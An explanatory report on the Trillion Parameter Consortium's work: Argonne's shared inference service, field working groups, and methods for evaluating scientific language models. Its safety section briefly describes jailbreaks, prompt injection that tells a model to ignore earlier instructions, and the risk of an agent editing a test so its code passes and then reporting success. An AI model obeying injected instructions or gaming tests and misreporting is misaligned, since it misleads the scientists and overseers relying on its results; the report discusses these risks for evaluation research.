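In a birds-of-a-feather session at TPC25, six centres described their attempts to solve this: Argonne, CSC in Finland, Taiwan's National Center for High-performance Computing, and three university centres in Texas, Pittsburgh and Illinois. The organisers proposed a shared web page and chat channel. A related session at SC25, a large supercomputing conference, covered which services to leave to companies and whether science should use open or closed models.

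Argonne's system is the best documented, and *FIRST* (Tanikanti, Côté and colleagues, 2025) describes its software. Programs send requests in the format OpenAI's service uses, so existing code needs little change. A gateway checks the user's identity and passes the request to Globus Compute, which forwards it to a cluster. If the model is already loaded, it processes the request. Otherwise the system submits a job, waits for nodes and loads the model. A model with 405 billion parameters needs at least 800 gigabytes of GPU memory. The system unloads the model after two hours without use.

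In its first ten months, the service handled 8.7 million requests from 76 people and generated over 10 billion tokens. That is about 114,000 requests per person, so programs must have sent most of them. The service averaged about 33 million tokens a day. In a test with a 70-billion-parameter model, a single node of Sophia, the 24-node cluster that hosts the service, produced 2,117 tokens a second, equivalent to 183 million a day. Argonne had far more capacity than its early users needed, although the cluster also runs other work.

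The gateway slows responses under light load. At one request a second, a typical answer took 9.2 seconds through the gateway and 3.0 seconds directly from the model, so an agent that makes 20 calls in a row would take about three minutes instead of one. Under heavy load the gateway was faster, because it queued requests that would have overwhelmed the model's own server. Running four copies of the model gave 2.9 times the output of one.

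By mid-2026 the service had grown to about 35 models, with about ten loaded at a time, according to Woodie (2026) in *New AI Inference Service Now Ready for Science at Argonne*. The full set includes open models from Google, Meta and OpenAI, as well as AuroraGPT. Scientists at 12 US Department of Energy laboratories can use the service without an Argonne computing account through projects in the Genesis Mission, the department's national AI programme. TPC membership alone does not appear to give access.

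Centres have several reasons to run such a service themselves. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *ALCF Launches First Large-Scale AI Inference Service for Open Science* emphasizes stability, because a company can change its model without notice, which makes an experiment hard to repeat. This is a strong argument for open models, whose weights a centre can keep. Privacy is a weaker reason in Argonne's case because, although the models run on its own machines, every request passes through Globus Compute, which runs on Amazon's cloud.

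The other reason is cost. Lab Manager's *Argonne National Laboratory Launches Large-Scale AI Inference Service for Open Science* argues that agents use so many tokens that commercial services can quickly become too expensive. With a shared service, individual scientists don't pay that bill, but the centre still pays for hardware, electricity and staff. Tanikanti and colleagues call their approach cost-effective but don't give a price per token. Whether it saves money overall depends on how busy the machines are, and at 33 million tokens a day, generating text on them would have been expensive.

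### The groups for scientific fields

The table covers seven fields, mostly from the Trillion Parameter Consortium's TPC25 programme. The programme labels BOF sessions but does not distinguish established working groups from prospective ones, so "working group" here includes both.

| Field | Status | Stated aim | Leads | Example of members' work shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and cancer | Working group; BOF at TPC26 | Shared datasets, model sharing, bias and safety, agents | Arvind Ramanathan, Tom Brettin, Miguel Vazquez, Silvia Crivelli, Heidi Hanson | Biomni, Stanford's biomedical agent |
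| Health care | Working group in 2024; no separate session at TPC25 | Listed by name only | Not listed | – |
| Materials | Working group | Compatible datasets, foundation models, agents that run robotic laboratories | Eliu Huerta, Samuel Blau | ChemGraph, Argonne's agent for molecular simulation |
| Earth systems | Working group | Faster prediction, and language-model tools for digital copies of the Earth | Po-Lun Ma | Climate in a Bottle, Nvidia's generator of climate states |
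| Fusion | BOF | Models with built-in physics for prediction, design and real-time control | William Tang, Shantenu Jha | Fast substitutes for plasma simulations |
| Electric grid (GridFM) | BOF | Graph-based foundation models of the grid | Kibaek Kim, Hendrik Hamann, Hongwei Jin | A graph neural network for grid analysis |
| Scientific software | Working group | Reliable generation, translation and checking of scientific code | Anshu Dubey, Valerie Taylor, Pete Beckman | CLEVER, a test of code generation with proofs |

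Everything in the last column belongs to the members who made it. Neither the programme nor Argonne's list for TPC26 names a dataset, model or tool that any of these groups produced jointly.

### Biology

The biology group has the most detailed agenda. In 2024 its leads wanted to build shared datasets for testing models, agree on ways to share models, and address bias and safety in biological data. Shared datasets matter because researchers cannot compare two protein models tested on different enzymes. In 2025 the leads added agents to the agenda, for tasks ranging from making discoveries to running a laboratory.

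The ten talks at TPC25 followed the newer part of that agenda more than the older. Six came from Argonne, and none had a shared dataset in its title. The closest was a talk from St. Jude Children's Research Hospital on federated learning, which could help research on childhood cancer because each hospital sees few cases and cannot freely share records. Matt Sinclair of Argonne spoke about designing peptides, short chains of amino acids, that bind to cancer targets. The method combines a generative model with simulations, much as MOFA does for crystals.

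The clearest results for biological agents came from Google DeepMind's AI co-scientist, which Vivek Natarajan presented in the conference's opening keynote. AIwire's *Agentic AI Sets the Tone at TPC25's Hackathon and Tutorial Plenary Session* (2025) reported that some of its agents propose hypotheses from recent papers, while others check and debate them. A ranking agent runs a tournament that scores each idea on novelty, testability, impact and safety, and another agent then revises the best ones. The system proposed three existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, of which only one strongly inhibited tumours in cell tests.

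One success in three is a good rate for drug candidates, although three is a tiny sample. Only the cell tests could separate the good proposal from the bad ones. At TPC25, Rick Stevens described this kind of limit with Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to the time that part took. If laboratory work takes four-fifths of a project, producing the hypotheses instantly shortens the project by at most a fifth. Ramanathan's BOF session on self-driving laboratories at TPC26 addressed the slower laboratory work.

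### The electric grid

Results about the grid are much easier to check. GridFM (Grid Foundation Model) is a community project of laboratories, universities and companies. Its leads introduced it to the consortium at the TPC25 session, so it is not a TPC product.

A grid is naturally a graph, with substations, generators and customers as points and power lines as connections. Electricity has to balance at every point. For point i, the real power entering the grid is

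P_i = Σ_j V_i V_j (G_ij cos θ_ij + B_ij sin θ_ij)

where V is voltage, θ_ij is the difference in phase between points i and j, and G and B describe the electrical properties of the network. A similar equation covers reactive power, which moves back and forth without doing useful work. Because each point's voltage affects its neighbours, ordinary software guesses all the voltages, measures the imbalance and corrects the guess until the equations hold.

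That is quick for one case, but operators need to know what happens when equipment fails. A grid with 1,000 lines has 1,000 possible single-line failures and 499,500 possible pairs. If each solution took a tenth of a second, checking all the pairs one after another would take about 14 hours. A trained model that took a millisecond per pair would finish in about eight minutes. Operators could then put its predicted voltages into the equations and use the ordinary method to recalculate the cases with large imbalances.

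A graph model can learn by filling in hidden values, much as a language model predicts missing text. This training method suits state estimation, the subject of Stefano Fenu's talk at TPC25. Local distribution grids have few sensors, so operators must infer most voltages from a handful of measurements. Another talk covered federated learning, which is useful because utilities are reluctant to reveal their network layouts.

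At TPC26, Kim led a session called "GridAI Model Team". Emon Dey spoke about how such models improve with scale on optimal power flow, the problem of finding the cheapest generator settings that keep the grid within its limits. Jin presented GridMind, an agentic workflow that assesses weather risks to the grid. The programmes include no accuracy figures for any of these models, so GridFM's speed and reliability remain open questions.

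### Scientific software

The software group changed its mind about AI fastest. In 2024, its leads considered it well known that generative AI wrote poor scientific code, because models had little such code to train on and people did not know how to prompt for it. They called for a systematic study of what reliable code would require. A year later, in their session description, they credited AI with "strong performance in scientific code generation".

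Part of the improvement came from letting the model run its code, read the errors and try again. The six TPC25 talks applied AI to particular jobs, such as translating programs into languages with few examples and rewriting parallel code to use less energy. Judging by their titles, none appears to be the systematic study that the leads had wanted. Such a study would still be useful, because running code catches only some mistakes. A climate program with a wrong unit conversion can compile and finish normally, as MOFA's badly configured simulations did.

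## Testing scientific skill, safety and trustworthiness

A wrong result that looks normal is hard to catch afterwards, so scientists need some idea beforehand of how far to trust a model. The Trillion Parameter Consortium's founding slides list what that would take, under the heading "Responsible AI for Scientific Use". A model should:

- align with human values and operational constraints
- obey the known laws of physics and logic when required
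- behave reproducibly
- cope with noise and changes in its operating environment
- respect privacy and resist attempts to extract restricted information
- comply with regulations and policies
- explain its reasoning and justify its conclusions

These goals are demanding for a language model because it normally picks each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers, and because next-token prediction does not guarantee that an answer respects conservation of energy. The founders did not propose a test for each goal. They left open how to compare the behaviour of different models and how to assess abilities that emerge unexpectedly.

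The consortium's founders planned for each group preparing training data to also design tests for its field, which would run on checkpoints during training. They thought that evaluating and then improving a model might take up to 30% more computing. They estimated that a trillion-parameter run on Aurora would take about a month, so the extra work could add about nine days.

The founders also wanted a formal procedure for testing any model associated with TPC before its release, and expected outsiders to treat the procedure as an example. No such procedure appears in the TPC25 programme or Argonne's list of TPC26 sessions. The consortium appears not to have released a model of its own, but the founders' wording would also cover AuroraGPT, which Argonne already offers through its inference service.

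### EVAL's agenda

The evaluation working group, EVAL, exists because very few of the standard benchmarks for general-purpose models' skill and trustworthiness concerned science. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In the Trillion Parameter Consortium's TPC25 programme, EVAL's leads credited benchmarks with much of the rapid progress in language models, because developers compete for high scores on them.

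EVAL held four sessions at TPC25, with 19 talks:

- **Introduction and benchmarks:** tests for research coding, biology, astrophysics and nuclear energy, and a keynote by Bo Li on risk assessment and guardrails for agents.
- **Uncertainty and safety:** how uncertainty builds up over an agent's decisions, and how to test a model without revealing either the model or the questions.
- **Automatic benchmark generation:** using language models to write questions and grade answers.
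- **Advanced evaluation:** tests of agents, and of models that assist with whole research projects.

A separate BOF session, led by Los Alamos National Laboratory, came closest to the founders' goal about physical law. Its organisers wanted scientific models to obey physical laws and quantify their own uncertainty, but warned that building in constraints can make a model less flexible.

EAIRA, Argonne's method for evaluating models as research assistants, is the most developed part of EVAL's agenda. *EAIRA* (2025) divides research into seven tasks, from posing a question to writing the report, and proposes four kinds of test. Multiple-choice and open-response tests each cover three tasks. Only lab-style and field-style experiments cover all seven, including literature searches and report writing.

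### Multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions test whether a model knows a fact or can take a short step of reasoning. A program can mark thousands of answers quickly, so most of the work is writing and checking the questions.

The Argonne team first tried having language models write the questions. For astronomy, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 4,425 questions, five on each of 885 review articles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 85.0%, GPT-4o 80.4% and Gemini 77.6%, so writing the questions gave Gemini no obvious advantage. For climate, GPT-4 wrote 752 questions from the reports of the UN's climate panel, but some tested the same fact in slightly different words.

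The team then combined questions written by people and by language models in AI4S, a test covering five sciences. At hackathons, 140 Argonne volunteers wrote 720 questions based on papers they chose, and language models wrote another 260. Experts checked the questions for correctness, relevance and difficulty. When the paper appeared, they had reviewed 317 questions and accepted 254, or 80%. The paper reports an acceptance rate of 25%, which it cites as a sign of how hard it is to write good questions, but that rate includes the 663 unreviewed questions as failures.

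The evidence for automatic checking is also weaker than the reported accuracy suggests. Mistral Large 2 rated each question, and a model trained on those ratings predicted the experts' decisions with 72% accuracy. That is higher than the 61% of questions with several reviews on which human reviewers agreed. But if 80% of the questions in the sample were acceptable, always predicting "accept" would have been 80% accurate.

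Llama 3 70B scored 26% on AI4S, where guessing would give 20%, and 49% on GPQA, a well-known set of graduate-level science questions. The team concluded that AI4S was harder. However, the volunteers could try their questions on small models such as Llama 3 before submitting them, so AI4S may be especially hard for Llama models. Normalised scoring, which usually adjusts for the length of each option, raised the model's AI4S score to 37%.

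*Evaluation of AI Model Scientific Skills* (Cappello, Getty and colleagues, 2026), the slides for a June 2026 TPC tutorial, describes two more ways such tests mislead. Some models score higher when the correct answers are moved to position A and lower when they are moved to D. Models may also have seen the questions in training. Phi and Mistral models, for example, tended to do better on a public set of school mathematics problems than on a private set built to match it. Argonne therefore planned to continue adding questions to AI4S and to keep about 70% of the new ones private.

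### Open responses

In an open-response test, the model has to produce an answer without a list of options. One such test, SciCode, has 80 research coding problems divided into 338 steps. At least two senior researchers checked each problem. An automated grader runs the model's code against test cases, and a problem counts as solved only if every step and the combined program work. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 7.7% of the problems.

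This strict rule can hide partial ability. A model with an independent 80% chance of getting each step right would solve only 41% of four-step problems.

Written explanations are harder to grade than code. For ALDbench, six experts wrote questions about atomic layer deposition, a way of growing materials one very thin layer at a time. Seven experts graded GPT-4o's answers from 1 to 5. The average was 3.7, but 36% of the questions received at least one below-average score. The experts also found at least five hallucinations, or claims the model made up. Answers to more specific questions tended to be less accurate.

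Experts cannot grade thousands of answers this way, so evaluators often use another language model as a judge. These models tend to favour longer answers, the first of two answers, and their own answers.

In the tutorial by Cappello and colleagues, Robert Underwood showed how hard it is to write instructions for a judge. The task was to write a program that finds the compression setting that makes scientific data files as small as possible while keeping a minimum quality. ChatGPT 5.4's first draft of a five-level marking scheme was vague, and the revised version still gave a solution too high a score. As a next step, Underwood suggested running the programs, counting how many settings each one tries, and measuring how close it gets to the best one. This is a much better test because it relies on measurement instead of the judge's opinion.

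### Lab-style experiments

In a lab-style experiment, an expert uses a model to work on a real research problem, and an AI specialist helps with the prompts. They give the same prompts to several models and record everything, then the expert analyses the responses. This shows how a model handles correction and where it gets stuck. Each attempt takes 4 to 12 hours. The Argonne team's five experiments took over 25 hours and 125 prompts.

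One experiment used a problem from David Keyes of KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia. It involves air flowing through a wind tunnel near the speed of sound, where a shock wave can form. The solution needs "upwinding", a calculation that accounts for the direction the flow comes from. In 2024, no model proposed upwinding unprompted. Most grades were C or D on a scale from A to F, where A represented the level of a scientist using Google. A year later, the reviewer compared o1-pro and Claude 3.7's grasp of the subject to that of a good doctoral student, but neither model's code would have handled the shock correctly.

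Lab-style results are detailed, but each depends on one problem and one expert's opinion. An expert who already knows the solution can also reveal it in the prompts.

### Rediscovering a prize-winning method

The team's checkpointing experiment shows how easily this happens. The researchers tested whether a model could rediscover DataStates-LLM, the best paper at HPDC 2024, a high-performance computing conference. The paper describes how to save a model's state with little interruption to training.

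Each training step has three phases. In the forward pass, the model makes predictions. In the backward pass, the system works out how to change each parameter to reduce the errors. The optimizer then updates the parameters. Because the parameters and the optimizer's records change only in this last phase, the system can copy them out of GPU memory during the next forward and backward passes. Training has to pause only if the copy is unfinished when the next update is due.

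The researchers asked for a design that would delay training as little as possible, with each checkpoint matching the model's state at the moment of the request. Their ten prompts ranged from requesting a literature search to asking at what point in the step training must wait. The response from o1-preview contained the main idea, and the slides conclude that "1 prompt was enough!" The slides report no working code or measured speed, so this conclusion is based on comparing the answer with the published method.

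The verdict is generous, because the model's answer closely follows the wording of a prompt reproduced in *EAIRA*. That prompt already specified copying in the background and asked how to use the major phases of a training step. The model mainly had to notice that the parameters stay fixed during two of those phases. It did, but it did not say that training must wait if the copy is late.

The paper was probably not in o1-preview's training data, since it appeared in June 2024 and OpenAI gives October 2023 as the data's cutoff. But the idea could have been, because CheckFreq, a 2021 system, already overlapped copying with the forward and backward passes. An engineer would still find the answer useful, but it is weak evidence that o1-preview could discover something new.

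### Field-style experiments and the AI Jam

Field-style experiments collect the questions scientists ask in their normal work and analyse the responses automatically. A computing centre could do this with the traffic through its shared model service. The method covers far more people and subjects than lab-style experiments, but gives less detail about why a response failed.

The largest test reported at TPC25 was the 1,000 Scientist AI Jam, held at nine US national laboratories on 28 February 2025. Cappello and colleagues put attendance at 1,500. The scientists tried reasoning models from OpenAI and Anthropic on more than 2,800 problems and assessed over 15,000 responses. Argonne accounted for 720 of the problems and 2,500 prompts. A judge model also scored the responses from 1 to 5 on a range of skills, and the average was about 2.8.

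That average is hard to interpret. Switching the judge from GPT-4o to o1 made little difference, but both are OpenAI models, as were three of the four models listed for the event, so the two judges could share a bias. The scientists had also come to try challenging problems, with OpenAI staff in the room, so conditions differed from their normal work. The average also doesn't show rare successes, such as the exact solution in statistical mechanics that the Brookhaven physicist obtained with o3-mini-high.

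### Uncertainty and hallucination

Average scores do little to help a scientist decide whether to believe a particular answer. The tutorial covers several ways to estimate a model's uncertainty. The simplest is to ask the model how confident it is. Others use the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens, or train a detector on its internal activity.

Another method is to ask the same question many times and group the answers by meaning. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, the uncertainty is

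H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

Suppose a chemist asks a model ten times for the product of a reaction. H is 0 if all the answers agree, 0.69 if they split evenly between two products, and 2.30 if all ten differ. A high value is a good reason to distrust the answer, but a low value is less informative because a model can make the same mistake ten times.

Asking the same question in a different form can reveal some of those mistakes. Chemists often write molecules as strings of characters, and aspirin has many valid strings. If a model predicts different values of the same property for two of them, at least one prediction must be wrong.

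According to the tutorial, which draws on a 2025 OpenAI paper, models hallucinate because most benchmarks reward guessing. On a question with five options, a random guess scores 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Deducting a quarter of a point for each wrong answer would remove the advantage, since 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0. AI4S, like most benchmarks, reports plain accuracy and so has the same flaw.

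### Safety, biosecurity and agents

The tutorial's safety section is mostly about people who misuse models. In a jailbreak, someone rewrites a forbidden request so the model will answer it. In a prompt injection, someone adds instructions to the text a model is processing, such as an instruction to ignore its earlier ones. Filters can block some attacks but can also flag specialist vocabulary as an attack. This is a particular problem in science, where a toxicologist, for example, has good reasons to ask about poisons.

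The tutorial describes WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which cost over $200,000 to develop. Its developers also showed how to remove this knowledge from a model. The model's score fell to chance, while its general knowledge barely changed. But a low score shows only that the model cannot pick the right option on its own. An agent with web access might still find the answer.

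Argonne researchers Chaturvedi, Bergerson and Mallick (2026) want tests designed for science. In *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications*, they argue that general safety benchmarks suit science poorly, cover too few of its particular dangers and encourage developers to tune models to the test. They distinguish reliability (accurate and reproducible answers) from safety (preventing accidental physical or biological harm) and security (preventing malicious misuse). Chaturvedi's TPC26 talk on new safety measures probably drew on this paper. In *Making LLMs safer for scientific applications*, Pieper lists open questions, including whether adversarial agents trained in one field can work in another and how to keep security measures from slowing emergency response.

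TPC26 also had BOF sessions on safety and alignment in agentic systems, led by Charlie Catlett, and on biological models, agents and biosecurity, led by Arvind Ramanathan. Argonne National Laboratory's list gives only the sessions' titles, times and leaders.

An agent might edit a test so that its code passes, and then report success. This danger fits poorly into Argonne's three categories because it involves neither an outside attack nor a physical accident. The closest topic in the tutorial is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. The tutorial does not cover agents that deceive users, cheat or evade oversight. Catlett's session was the natural place to discuss them. The omission from the tutorial is serious because the consortium's members now build agents that submit jobs and run experiments.

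### Which tests still separate strong models

Strong models have steadily saturated older benchmarks, scoring so close to the maximum that the results no longer distinguish between them. Cappello and colleagues note, for example, that the top models had passed 95% on the public school mathematics problems by April 2024. The best score on ARC-AGI 2, a set of visual puzzles, had risen from under 5% to 85% by the time of the tutorial. The best score on its successor, in which a model has to learn an unfamiliar game by playing it, was still 0.5%, though stronger models have come out since.

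Multiple-choice tests are now the least useful of EAIRA's four kinds of evaluation for comparing the best models. On a test with 254 questions, a score of 95% has a standard error of 1.4 points, so a two-point lead could easily be due to chance. A few mistakes in the answer key could also change the ranking. The tests remain useful for small models and for checking progress during training.

Open-response tests stay useful for longer when the score has no fixed maximum. SciCode cannot distinguish between models that solve all 80 of its problems, but a program for Underwood's compression task can keep improving by finding a good setting in fewer tries.

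Real use separates strong models better than benchmarks do. Lambert's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* gives the example of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out in the same week of February 2026. Their benchmark scores were very close, but people found differences when using them, including in how they behaved on long tasks. This favours lab-style and field-style experiments. Field-style experiments have larger samples than lab-style ones, but an automatic judge may miss errors in work it could not have done itself.

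Lab-style experiments on unsolved problems are probably the best test of the strongest models, because the model cannot have memorised the solution and the expert cannot give it away. But they are slow. At six hours per attempt, comparing five models on 20 problems would take one expert 600 hours, or 15 working weeks, and new models might well come out before then.
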